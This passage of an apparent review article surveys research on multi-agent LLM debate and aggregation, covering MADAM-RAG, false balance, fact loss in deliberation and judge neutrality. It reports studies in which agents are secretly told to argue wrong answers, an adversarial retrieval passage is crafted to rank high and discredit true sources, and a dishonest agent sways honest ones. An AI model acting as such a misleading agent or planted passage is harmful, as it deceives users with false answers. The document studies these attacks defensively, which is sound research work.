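| Best model's answers, merged by the general model | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Best model's answers, merged by the same model | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

On code and mathematics, every mixture did worse than one answer from the best model. The aggregator can also lower accuracy. When the general model merged six answers from the mathematics model, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with a single answer from the mathematics model.

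Variety still helps when it doesn't lower quality. Li and colleagues fitted a linear model to about 70 mixtures for each test,

$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma$$

where $t$ is the accuracy after merging, $q$ the average accuracy of the proposers and $d$ a measure of how varied their answers are. They put $q$ and $d$ on the same scale to make the coefficients comparable. Both coefficients were positive on all three tests, but quality mattered more. On MATH, for example, $\alpha$ was 4.7 and $\beta$ was 2.8. In another experiment, the general model had merged 30 of its own answers to MMLU questions. Adding answers from an equally good model raised accuracy by around 2%, while adding answers from a model that was 5% worse lowered it by more than 1.5%.

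This advice is hard to apply to MADAM-RAG. Its agents are already copies of one model, and they differ because they have read different documents. Using only the best agent would require knowing in advance which document to trust, and it would also discard correct answers when the question is ambiguous.

### What sways an aggregator

Wang and colleagues want the aggregator to weigh the evidence behind each answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much other features of the responses influence a model in this role. One model read the answers and reasons of five others and made the final decision. From zero to five of the others were secretly instructed to argue for the same wrong answer. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the social bias test BBQ, and a test of when and how to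 use software tools.

Most models remained fairly accurate with one or two misleading responses, but their accuracy collapsed with three, which made the wrong answer the majority. With five, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, also dropped sharply at three. The deciding models became less accurate as misleading responses increased, even on the BBQ questions that came with a text containing the answer. When Ko and colleagues asked a model to explain one such mistake, its explanation mentioned following "the majority of the responses".

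In the main experiments, the deciding model was told not to explain its answer, which may have made it less likely to check the reasons it had read. An aggregator that has to write an explanation, as in MADAM-RAG, might do somewhat better. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that the majority's view likewise prevailed in repeated group discussions led by a moderator, even when the moderator had started out with the opposite view.

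Li and colleagues use this sensitivity to repetition deliberately. One version of their method merges a long series of answers in batches with six places each. The first three places hold copies of the merged answer so far, to bias the aggregator towards it. This keeps the output stable, but a new answer has to compete with three copies of the old one.

Long answers are persuasive too. Ko and colleagues had one misleading model write between one sentence and three paragraphs, while the other four each wrote a single sentence. The longer argument lowered accuracy on most tasks. On the BBQ questions whose text contained the answer, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points when the misleading argument grew to three paragraphs. This suggests that a dissenting agent's chance of prevailing depends partly on how much it writes, though the experiment can't separate length from content, because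 a longer argument also has room for more invented evidence.

The deciding model was also more easily misled by more capable models, especially ones from its own family. In one case, Qwen2.5 7B received four correct responses from copies of itself and one wrong response from Qwen2.5 14B, and it followed the wrong one. An aggregator can therefore side with a minority for bad reasons as well as good ones. Claims of expertise and logical-sounding arguments made Qwen2.5 14B less accurate on MMLU-Pro but had little effect on the 7B model.

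The order of the responses could also matter, but Ko and colleagues shuffled it in every trial to keep it from affecting their results, so their study can't show how large the effect is. In MADAM-RAG, each agent reads only one document, so the order of the documents can't influence the individual agents. But the aggregator reads the agents' responses as a list and could still favor the first or last one.

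## How unresolved dissent is presented as equally valid answers

When models disagree, an aggregator can write an unweighted list, which names several answers without indicating how strong the evidence for each one is, instead of choosing one. If the question has only one right answer, such a list presents a false answer as equally valid, an error known in journalism as false balance.

### How a false answer stays on the list

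MADAM-RAG's aggregator has little to check the agents' responses against, yet Wang and colleagues' prompt tells it to give every correct answer under the heading "All Correct Answers". When the aggregator has no grounds for rejecting an answer, the easiest way to follow this instruction is to include the answer. The required format has room for an explanation but not for how likely each answer is.

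Giving every document its own agent protects rare answers, but it also makes unresolved dissent more likely to appear as an equally valid answer. In a list of distinct answers, an answer from seven agents gets one entry, the same as an answer from one agent.

The debate can also end without resolving the disagreement, because it stops once every agent repeats its previous answer, whether the agents agree or are deadlocked.

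Suppose the third agent in the Michael Jordan example never changes its answer. After the aggregator rejects 1998 in the first round, this agent rereads its document, which gives an exact date of birth in 1998, and answers 1998 again. The other three agents also repeat their answers, so the debate ends after the second round, and the aggregator writes the final output from the same four answers it had at the start. More rounds would probably not help, because the third agent would read the same document each time.

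The aggregator may reject 1998 again. But if it includes that year, the user sees "1963, 1956, 1998". The list doesn't show that 1956 belongs to a different man, while 1998 is a conflicting claim about the player born in 1963.

### A test of four designs

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured how often a debate ends in such a list. The study compared four RAG systems, all using GPT-5-mini:

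- The single-prompt system reads ten retrieved passages at once and answers.
- The searching system can run more searches and open individual passages before it answers.
- The recursive system collects all the passages from relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600, and writes code to inspect them and to call the model on selected parts.
- The debate system is a reimplementation of MADAM-RAG in which ten agents read one passage each.

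Korn tested the systems on 921 factual questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set, keeping only questions for which the search returned at least one passage with the right answer. Each system answered every question under three conditions: with clean passages, with a plainly written false passage added to the collection, and with an adversarial passage added instead. The adversarial passage gave the same false answer but was worded to rank high in the search and to make accurate sources look unreliable.

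GPT-5-mini also judged the replies, sorting them into seven categories. Three are for right answers stated confidently, with some doubt, or with a warning about a bad source. Two are for wrong answers stated confidently or with doubt. The sixth, hedging, is for replies that present several answers without choosing one, and the seventh is for replies with no definite answer. The table combines the three right categories into one group and the two wrong ones into another, and gives the percentage of replies.

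| Passages | System | Right | Several answers, no choice | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Single prompt | 92.0 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| | Searching | 92.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| | Recursive | 91.5 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| | Debate | 56.6 | 29.6 | 2.0 | 11.7 |
| Plain false passage | Single prompt | 63.5 | 12.1 | 23.1 | 1.3 |
| | Searching | 83.9 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| | Recursive | 77.5 | 6.0 | 16.3 | 0.2 |
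| | Debate | 41.5 | 42.8 | 1.9 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial passage | Single prompt | 16.5 | 10.9 | 72.6 | 0.1 |
| | Searching | 51.5 | 18.2 | 29.3 | 1.0 |
| | Recursive | 69.1 | 1.5 | 29.2 | 0.2 |
| | Debate | 26.8 | 52.2 | 1.5 | 19.4 |

When nobody had planted a false passage, the debate system was right 56.6% of the time, compared with about 92% for the other systems. It listed rival answers without choosing one on 29.6% of the questions. Even if every one of those lists had contained the right answer and every user had picked it, the system would have been right only 86.2% of the time.

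False passages made the lists more common. With the adversarial passage, more than half of the debate system's replies were lists. It almost never committed to a wrong answer, whereas the single-prompt system did on 72.6% of questions. But the debate system also gave the right answer only about half as often as the searching system, a trade-off Korn describes as "safe but useless".

Korn also reports attack success rates, which make the debate system look much worse. With the adversarial passage, its rate was 51.9%, the second highest after the single prompt's 83.0%. Since only 1.5% of the debate system's replies gave a wrong answer, nearly all of its counted successes must have been lists that included the false answer. Most of the single prompt's successes were replies that asserted the false answer, which is a very different outcome for the user.

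The search returned the adversarial passage for nearly every question, but returned the plain false passage for only about 61.5% of questions (94.5% in the recursive system). To separate the effect of wording from that of retrieval, Korn compared the two on questions where both were returned. The adversarial wording raised the attack success rate by 32.2 percentage points against the single prompt. Against the debate system, the difference was −1.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Korn suggests that the debate may remove persuasive wording before the aggregator writes its reply, but the false answer still reaches the list.

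### Why the debate system hedged

One of Korn's questions is which shortstop has won the most Gold Gloves, baseball's annual fielding awards. The answer is Ozzie Smith, but the adversarial passage named Omar Vizquel. The searching system answered Smith and mentioned that one document incorrectly put Vizquel first. The debate system's aggregator listed both men, explaining that the agents had cited inconsistent documents, so "both are possible correct answers". In the same explanation, it mentioned two agents whose documents gave Smith 13 awards and Vizquel 11, which was enough to choose between them. On another question, about the origin of the name Marilyn, seven agents supported the right answer and one supported the false one, and the aggregator again listed both.

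According to Korn, the system can detect disagreement but not resolve it, because the agents have difficulty reaching consensus and the aggregator's prompt doesn't enable it to decide between conflicting answers. Korn suggests giving more weight to agents that agree with the majority, or giving the aggregator information about how credible each source is. The first remedy would probably have corrected the Marilyn answer, but it would also make it easier to lose a correct minority answer.

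The lists on clean passages may have arisen partly because Korn's selection guaranteed only that at least one of the ten passages contained the right answer. An agent whose passage is merely related to the question may give a related but wrong answer, and it has no other passage to use. A model that reads all ten at once can ignore the unhelpful ones. Some of the lists may also have been legitimate. Korn removed questions for which the planned false answer was also correct, but this would not have caught every ambiguous question.

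The 56.6% may reflect Korn's implementation more than the design of MADAM-RAG. Korn's agents read one another's full responses, as in the code Wang and colleagues published, whereas their paper describes agents that read the aggregator's summary. Korn also notes that the original was built for models that run locally, but this is a weaker caveat because Wang and colleagues got their results with GPT-4o mini through a company's servers too. All of Korn's results come from one model and one set of questions.

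The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with a human labeller on 86.5% of 384 replies. About a quarter of the replies it called hedging belonged in another category, and it missed about a sixth of the replies that did hedge. These errors are too small to explain the gap between the debate system's hedging rate of 29.6% and the other systems' 1.6% to 3.6%, unless they are concentrated in the debate system's replies. That is possible, since a heading such as "All Correct Answers" might influence the judge. Korn's sample was too small to check each system separately.

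### When a list is the right reply

Some questions should get more than one answer, such as Cattan and colleagues' example, "Who has the biggest airport?" King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the largest by area, while Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers. As with the two Michael Jordans, each answer is true of a different reading of the question, and a good reply makes clear which answer goes with which reading.

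Presenting answers as equally valid can mislead when the question has only one meaning. When asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model gave both 258 and "over 260" as if its sources disagreed, but 258 was out of date. When asked when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out, another model gave the correct premiere date and then a false one from an inaccurate page. This second reply would pass any test that only checks whether the right answer appears in the text.

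Cattan and colleagues tested whether replies contain the right answer and whether they handle conflict among search results appropriately. They gave six model configurations, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each. With an ordinary prompt, the models included the right answer in 87% to 92% of cases where one existed, but only 59% to 68% of all replies handled the conflict as the researchers thought a person would.

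The best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, often expressed needless doubt or mentioned several possible answers when the sources agreed or some were merely outdated. But when informed people disagreed, it often gave only one side or strongly favoured one, and just 36.2% of its replies to such questions were appropriate. These tests involved no debate, so needless hedging is not limited to debating agents.

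### What equal weight costs the user

Suppose a reply names two answers without weights, and one of them is 90% likely to be right. A user with no other information may treat each as 50% likely. The Brier score measures the cost of this mistake. It is the squared difference between the probability someone assigns to an answer and what turns out to be true, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better. If the leading answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the user assigns it a probability $q$, the expected score is

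$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.9$, the expected score is 0.09 for a user who is told the correct probability and 0.25 for one who reads the list as 50–50. The extra 0.16 comes entirely from the missing weights.

A reply that stated only the leading answer and left the user certain of it would have an expected score of 0.10. By this measure, hiding the dissent does much less harm than presenting it as equal. If the leading answer has probability $p$ of being right, stating it alone has an expected score of $1-p$, so the unweighted list is better only when $p$ is below 75%. A user who has to act on the unweighted list also does worse, because picking an entry at random gives the right answer half the time rather than 90% of the time.

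Users may not read a list of answers as 50–50. Someone who remembers watching Michael Jordan play in the 1980s, for example, will reject 1998 at once. Korn ranks lists as safer than replies with no answer, because a list preserves the right answer and warns the user to check. Korn acknowledges that this order could be reversed in high-stakes settings, where people might act on any answer they see. Korn and Cattan et al. judged the text of the replies and did not test what readers concluded from them, so their results can't show how often people take a list to mean 50–50.

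### Better ways to report a split

The simplest improvement is to say how many sources support each answer and which ones they are. Asked who became chief executive of Wipro in 2016, Korn's searching system named the right person, mentioned the one document that disagreed, and explained that it was following the majority. But support from seven of eight sources does not make an answer 87.5% likely to be correct, because several may have copied the same page. Users have a chance to notice this if the system names its sources.

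A labelled minority report goes further. It gives one answer, then records the dissent, its source and the reason for rejecting it. For the basketball player, it could read, "He was born in 1963. One document gives 1998, but he won a college championship in 1982." The reply is still useful if the aggregator picks the wrong answer. In the treasure chest problem, a user who reads "560, though one agent got 595 and objects that the others subtracted 35 twice" can check the sum and see that the minority was right.

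Korn's ideal reply gives the right answer and warns about the conflicting source, but such replies were uncommon. With the adversarial passage, the judge put 21.6% of the debate system's replies in this category, 14.9% of the searching system's and 7.5% of the single prompt's. Only about half of those replies belonged there, so the true shares are probably much lower.

When Cattan and colleagues had models classify the kind of conflict and then write a reply with that label in the prompt, the share of appropriate replies rose by 9 points on average. Classifying and replying in one step raised it by 5.5 points, and supplying the correct label, chosen by human annotators, raised it by 24. This last gain came from how the models presented what they had found. The share of replies containing the right answer barely changed, though Korn cites the 24 points as a gain in accuracy.

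Even the most accurate model identified the kind of conflict correctly only 65.3% of the time. When Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning classified the conflict before replying, its rate of appropriate replies rose from 36.2% to 73.3% on questions where opinions conflict, but fell from 78.4% to 74.7% on questions with no conflict. When it classified and replied in one step, the rate on questions with no conflict fell further, to 71.0%. Asking a model to look for conflict can apparently lead it to identify conflict that isn't there. When the model was given the correct label, its rate on these questions was 90.1%.

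A system can also abstain, which is appropriate when the evidence supports no answer. If it abstained at every disagreement, it would withhold many answers that its sources could support. Korn's debate system gave no answer to 11.7% of the questions with clean passages, although the search had always found at least one passage with the right answer. Instructions alone don't seem to teach models when to abstain. The untrained models that Mishra and colleagues tested did poorly at this even with a 1,965-word prompt that gave the full rules. Their trained models did about as well with a 40-word prompt as with the long one.

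### Measuring whether a reply acknowledges conflict

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for replies that sound more certain than their sources allow. A language model splits the reply into separate claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting, or irrelevant. For claim $i$, let $D_i^+$ be the set of supporting documents and $D_i^-$ the set of contradicting ones. A claim is in conflict if neither set is empty.

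The first score, ConflictScore-Count, is the share of the reply's claims that are in conflict. The second, ConflictScore-Ratio, also reflects how lopsided the evidence is. For a reply with $n$ claims, it is

$$\text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+|+|D_i^-|}$$

Lower scores are better. In the paper's worked example, four of the six claims are in conflict, so the first score is 0.67, and the second is 0.38. The same reply would get a perfect score on an earlier measure, FActScore, because at least one document supports each claim.

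The count and the ratio can give different scores on the Michael Jordan question. Suppose a reply makes two claims, that the player was born in 1963 and the professor in 1956. One document supports the first claim and one contradicts it, while the second claim is undisputed. The reply scores 0.5 on the count and 0.25 on the ratio. If the first claim instead reads "sources give the player's birth year as 1963 or 1998", both documents support it and neither contradicts it, because Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. The reply then scores 0, the best possible score, on both measures.

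ConflictScore therefore penalises the correct reply and rewards the unweighted list. It can detect overconfidence but not false balance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it treats all documents as equally reliable and suggest weighting them by trustworthiness.

Detecting the conflicts is the easier part. Given 2,293 claims with their documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash was 93.5% accurate at deciding whether the evidence on each claim conflicted. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the test data rather than to the model.

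Telling models to hedge had little effect on their scores. Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports on 100 contested topics, using documents that disagreed. With no advice about conflict, 51.3% of the claims in GPT-5.4 mini's reports were in conflict, compared with 50.2% after detailed instructions to hedge and attribute statements to their sources. For Qwen3 32B, the detailed instructions raised the figure from 53.9% to 55.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because a sentence such as "A reports X, while B reports Y" can be split into two claims, one for each side. A careful account of a minority position could then score worse than a vague sentence that mentions both answers.

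Showing a model the conflicts in its evidence can also help it choose an answer. Liu and colleagues tested four models on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model answered using web pages, received the conflicts that ConflictScore had found, and answered again. The final answers were 0.8 to 2.2 points more accurate than those from a prompt that only encouraged the model to consider the evidence carefully. In one case, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. After reviewing the conflict, it switched to the wrong answer because several pages stated that chewing was illegal too.

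### How products display disagreement

Some commercial products now consult several models and show users where they differ. Microsoft (2026) describes Council, a feature of Researcher, the research tool in its Copilot assistant. One model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a complete report, and a judge model then summarises where the reports agree, where they diverge, and what each contributes that the other doesn't. On its help page, Microsoft invites users to compare the reports, then choose one or combine them.

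Because the two models write their reports separately, neither can defer to the other. Both full reports remain available, so the user can check whether the summary describes a disagreement fairly, though this means reading two long documents. When only two models disagree, there is no majority to report, so the user has to judge the evidence.

Perplexity's Model Council produces a single answer. According to Thomson Reuters, three models from different companies answer the question and a fourth combines their answers. AiNews reports that the product shows where the models agree and disagree, and that the fourth model also "resolves conflicts". If it resolves a conflict in favour of the wrong answer, the record of the disagreement can alert the user.

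## What debate does to questions on which people legitimately differ

Researchers can't score a debate for accuracy when informed people answer the question differently. Suppose a woman has repeatedly reminded her boyfriend to renew his passport before a trip they have both paid for. She decides to say nothing more and to go alone if he misses the deadline. People who know all this still disagree about whether she is wrong, so there is no right answer to compare the output with. Researchers can instead measure whether the relevant facts and the different positions remain at the end of the discussion.

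### Tracing facts through a discussion

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both with a method called DelibTrace. They used 710 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum, including the passport case, and 1,044 news stories likely to divide readers, each with a yes-or-no question.

GPT-5 broke each story into short facts, on average about 12 for a moral dilemma and 16 for a news story, and marked about eight per story as critical, meaning that they could influence the answer. It then sorted the facts into four overlapping sets, each covering part of the story. Each agent received one set and an assigned stance, and wrote an opening post that had to mention every fact in its set. In each of three further rounds, the agents read other agents' posts and wrote a new paragraph. They read everyone's posts in the fully connected version, only their immediate neighbours'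 posts in the chain, and posts from at most three others in the tree.

Together, the opening posts contained nearly every critical fact. The table shows the percentage of critical facts that still appeared in at least one agent's post after three rounds.

| Model | Moral, full | Moral, tree | Moral, chain | News, full | News, tree | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 32.2 | 27.6 | 27.3 |
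| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 70.9 |

GPT-4.1 lost more than 72% of the critical facts from the news stories in both the tree and chain conditions. Qwen lost between 22% and 30% across all six conditions, so the choice of model mattered far more than which agents read which posts.

Wan and colleagues also score each agent separately, and by this measure the losses of critical facts are larger, between 60 and 85 percentage points. If $B$ is the set of facts an agent started with and $\hat{B}$ the set in its latest post, the score is the Jaccard index,

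$$J(B, \hat{B}) = \frac{|B \cap \hat{B}|}{|B \cup \hat{B}|}$$

One agent in the passport discussion started with six facts and finished with three, two of its original facts and one from the other agents' posts. Its score is 2/7, or 28.6%. Without the new fact, it would have scored 2/6, or 33.3%. The index therefore falls when an agent learns a fact from the others, so the figures in the table are a better guide to what disappeared.

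### Omission and loss

A shorter statement isn't necessarily worse. The opening prompt required every fact, while the later prompts required one coherent paragraph that also considered the other agents' views. Agents still had to keep their facts and details as far as possible, but they couldn't follow all of these instructions without leaving something out.

Rewriting alone explains only a small part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts on the news stories without reading anyone else's, their coverage of critical facts fell by 19.2 points, compared with 67.8 points in the full discussion. But an agent that responds to others has less room for its own facts, so the extra loss could come from conformity, lack of space, or both. GPT-4.1 also tends to be brief, averaging 87 words when asked to describe 100 news articles, while Qwen averaged 133 and Gemini 146. Length doesn't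 fully explain the loss, since Gemini wrote longer descriptions than Qwen but kept fewer facts on the news stories.

In this experiment, though, agents can't recover a fact once it is missing from every post, because after the opening post an agent's prompt contains its own previous post and the posts it can read, but not its original facts. MADAM-RAG's agents avoid this problem by rereading their documents in every round. An aggregator could also avoid it by reading the opening posts together with the final ones. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared ledger of evidence, which would have a similar effect, and acknowledge that future work needs to distinguish harmful loss from useful compression.

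To estimate the harm from losing facts during the discussion, GPT-5 was asked to judge whether the facts still present in any post would seriously mislead a reader about the story. The share of misleading cases rose from 31.0% after the first round to 64.5% after the third on the moral dilemmas, and from 33.9% to 58.4% on the news stories. The surviving facts were slightly more general than the lost ones (2.73 against 2.33 on a five-point scale). The facts that all agents mentioned were misleading in about 90% of cases or more, but this was already true after the first round. This is weak evidence about the discussion's effect, because the agents had started with different facts.

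Another test used moral cases on which nearly all people agree and which a single model had judged correctly from the full text. After agents discussed these cases, their majority was wrong in 19.2% of them. Discussion can therefore lead to a wrong judgement where a single model was right. The test does not show whether discussion makes judgements worse overall, because it excluded the cases that the single model had misjudged and that discussion might have corrected.

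### How the positions converge

To measure how divided the agents are, Wan and colleagues use stance entropy. If $p(\theta)$ is the share of agents with stance $\theta$, then

$$H = -\sum_{\theta \in \{\text{yes},\,\text{no}\}} p(\theta)\,\ln p(\theta)$$

For five agents split three to two, the entropy is $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 0.67$, close to the maximum of 0.69 for an even split. A split of four to one gives 0.50, and unanimity gives 0. Entropy is the same whichever side is ahead, and it doesn't capture positions between yes and no. The agent in the passport discussion first called the woman wrong and ended by saying that her choice wasn't wrong, although it would still have preferred one last reminder. Computing the entropy requires counting that final position as a plain yes or no.

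Entropy in the GPT-4.1 discussions fell steadily from round to round. Telling the agents to keep their original views kept entropy much higher but made little difference to how many facts were retained. A system can therefore preserve disagreement while losing many of the facts behind it.

Mixing models from different developers seemed to help groups keep facts. On the news stories, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents kept 59.8% of the critical facts, compared with 35.7% for a group of three different OpenAI models. This may simply be because Gemini and Qwen keep more facts. The individual scores of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 in fully connected groups average 56.2%, only slightly below the mixed group's score.

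The agents' final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on who read whose posts. Wan and colleagues conclude that discussion pulls agents towards the model's prior, the view it would tend to take anyway. But the model had read the whole story before it answered directly, so a match could also mean that the agents pooled their facts and reached the conclusion those facts favour. Wan and colleagues' conclusion has some independent support. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's prior during a debate.

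A single dishonest agent could also move the group. In fully connected GPT-4.1 discussions of the news stories, Wan and colleagues gave one agent a false account and the opposite stance from the rest. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs, and 37.4% of the honest agents included it in their own conclusions. When the claim entered a discussion early, it disappeared by the end in only 12.6% of cases. In the worst setting, 82.4% of the honest agents moved to the dishonest agent's side.

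GPT-4.1 had identified all of these accounts as false when it could compare them with the full article, but no agent in the discussion had it. The researchers also counted partial statements of the claim, so their count may include some posts that mentioned the claim only to question it.

The dishonest agent reduced the survival of true facts by less than Wan and colleagues suggest. They compare the 19.3% of critical facts that survived with the agent to 46.5% without it, but the 46.5% is from the moral dilemmas. The figure for news stories without the agent is 32.2%, so the drop is about 13 points rather than 27.

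### Whether a debate makes a judge take sides

Some debates end with a judge, who can choose a side or leave the question open. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested how often judges choose a side when they arguably shouldn't. Their No-Consensus Benchmark has about 900 questions from ten datasets in seven categories: moral dilemmas, unclear causes, ambiguous inferences, unsolved scientific questions, public controversies, cultural norms and matters of taste. One question is whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where the researchers had data on how people answered, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

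In each debate, two copies of a model argued opposing positions over three rounds and could not switch sides. A third copy then named a winner or declared a tie, which counted as neutral. For comparison, the model also answered the questions directly, with "debatable" or a similar reply as an option, and judged pairs of short statements without a debate. The table gives the percentage of neutral results, averaged over the ten datasets.

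| Model | Answering directly | Judging two short statements | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.7 | 11.4 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4 | 0.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8 | 0.4 | 61.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.8 | 13.1 | 37.6 |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate does not preserve neutrality. All five models were less neutral after a debate than when they answered directly, but they were even less neutral when they judged two short statements. Most of the loss of neutrality therefore seems to come from asking a model to compare two texts, and debate may even reduce that loss, although the two kinds of judge had different prompts. A judge can also find one side's arguments better without thinking the question is settled.

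The high neutrality scores for direct answers depend partly on the wording of the prompt. When GPT-4o answered freely, with no neutral option offered, its neutrality fell from 85% to 31% on questions where web pages conflict, and from 73% to 21% on everyday moral dilemmas. It was about as neutral after a debate, at 34.5% and 20.5%. On public controversies, however, 78% of its free answers were neutral, while only 28% of its debates ended in a tie.

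How often a debate ended in a tie depended much more on the judge than on the debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, whichever model had argued, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62% to 65%. On some datasets, Llama 3.1 8B was neutral more often after a debate than before. On ambiguous inferences, its rate of neutral judgments rose from 10% to 59%.

Neutrality isn't always the right aim. Radharapu and colleagues point out that laws on drinking alcohol differ between countries, so a developer may want a model to give the local answer. They also accept that people may dispute whether a question such as "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" belongs in the benchmark.

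### One statement or several positions

Even when neutrality is appropriate, a tie doesn't help a reader much, because it leaves out the positions and the reasons for them. Alternatives include writing a single statement that most participants can accept and reporting each position with its reasons.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, writes single statements for groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes its steps. The participants first write their opinions. A language model drafts candidate statements, for example 32, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. A simulated election based on these predictions selects the statements that go to the group. The participants rank these statements and criticise the winner, and the system then writes revised statements that take the criticism into account.

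The best argument for a single statement is that groups often have to act together, and a list of positions doesn't help them decide what to do. Drafting and criticism also give a minority some influence over the text, which it wouldn't have if it just lost a vote. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, which incorporated dissenting views rather than appealing only to the majority.

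The best argument for reporting the positions is that people can agree on a text because it leaves out whatever divides them. A reader then can't tell what the minority objected to or whether the objection was good. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also cites Volpe's more basic objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Volpe adds that Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not want deliberation structured with consensus as its goal.

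The case for reporting positions is even stronger when the debaters are language models rather than people. A statement gains some authority when people accept it, but not when copies of a model do, because nobody has consented to anything. A person who asks a chatbot about a contested question doesn't need to reach agreement with anyone, and the reasons on each side are more useful to them than wording that satisfied five agents. Reporting positions on such a question differs from listing factual answers without weighting them, because that list includes a false answer the aggregator should have rejected.

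Some methods combine the two approaches. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, which maps disagreement by grouping participants according to how they vote on one another's statements. It also describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a short slate of statements that represents a group's opinions in proportion. Readers can see from the proportions how many people hold each view, but not which view is right.

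### Bridging statements for political parties

A single statement has a stronger claim to authority if the agents represent real people. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from their votes, speeches and other parliamentary records between 2003 and 2023. The agents discussed 12 legislative projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The aim was to produce a bridging statement for each party on each project, expressing common ground while keeping as much of the diversity within the party as possible.

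Each agent writes a position that matches its lawmaker's recorded vote. A mediator model reads the positions and drafts four candidate statements of at most 200 tokens (about 150 words). The agents comment on what each draft gets right, leaves out or distorts, and their verdicts are converted to ratings from 1 to 5. The mediator keeps the draft with the highest average rating and uses the comments on it to write the next four. This process runs for five rounds. The agents never revise their own positions or read one another's, so agents in the minority can't concede during the discussion.

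Gudiño-Rosero then measures how many of a party's factions a statement represents. The factions are groups of lawmakers who tended to vote alike in earlier parliamentary votes. With $K$ factions and an average rating of $\bar{r}_k$ from faction $k$, the coverage of a statement $S$ is

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{\bar{r}_k \ge 3.75\}$$

where the bold 1 stands for one if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't. Suppose 13 agents form factions of five, four, two and two, and only the two largest give a statement a high enough rating. Nine of the 13 agents are in factions that the statement represents, but its coverage is only 0.5, because a small faction counts as much as a large one. The mediator's rule for choosing drafts doesn't have this property. It uses the average over all agents, which favours the larger factions.

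The table shows the number of projects on which the generated statements had clearly higher coverage than the party's press release. The ratings in the second column come from a model that read the lawmakers' speeches on the same projects instead of their earlier records. The last column gives the correlation between the two kinds of rating for the press releases.

| Party | Higher coverage, rated from records | Higher coverage, rated from speeches | Correlation |
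|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | – |

The comparison is biased towards the generated statements. The agents that rated them had also supplied the comments that shaped them, whereas the press releases were written without those comments and were meant to win over voters rather than to represent a party's own factions. The ratings also come from agents, not lawmakers, and the low correlations for the Centre and the Swiss People's Party are a reason to doubt that those agents' ratings reflect what the lawmakers would think.

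The mediator seemed useful. When Gudiño-Rosero removed it and let each agent propose a statement, coverage fell for all three parties tested. Giving each faction its own mediator, which sent a summary to a central mediator, improved coverage for the Greens and the Centre but lowered it for the other parties tested.

The Centre opposed a proposal for a national climate fund. Its press release gives the cost, up to 9.5 billion francs a year, and the roughly 2 billion that the federal government already spends on climate protection and the energy transition. The generated bridging statement raises more concerns, including pressure on the cantons and too much centralisation, but contains no figures. Neither text indicates whether any of the party's lawmakers supported the fund.

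## Does debate give more truthful answers than a vote?

Researchers can measure whether debate improves accuracy on questions that have a right answer. The result depends heavily on what they compare debate with.

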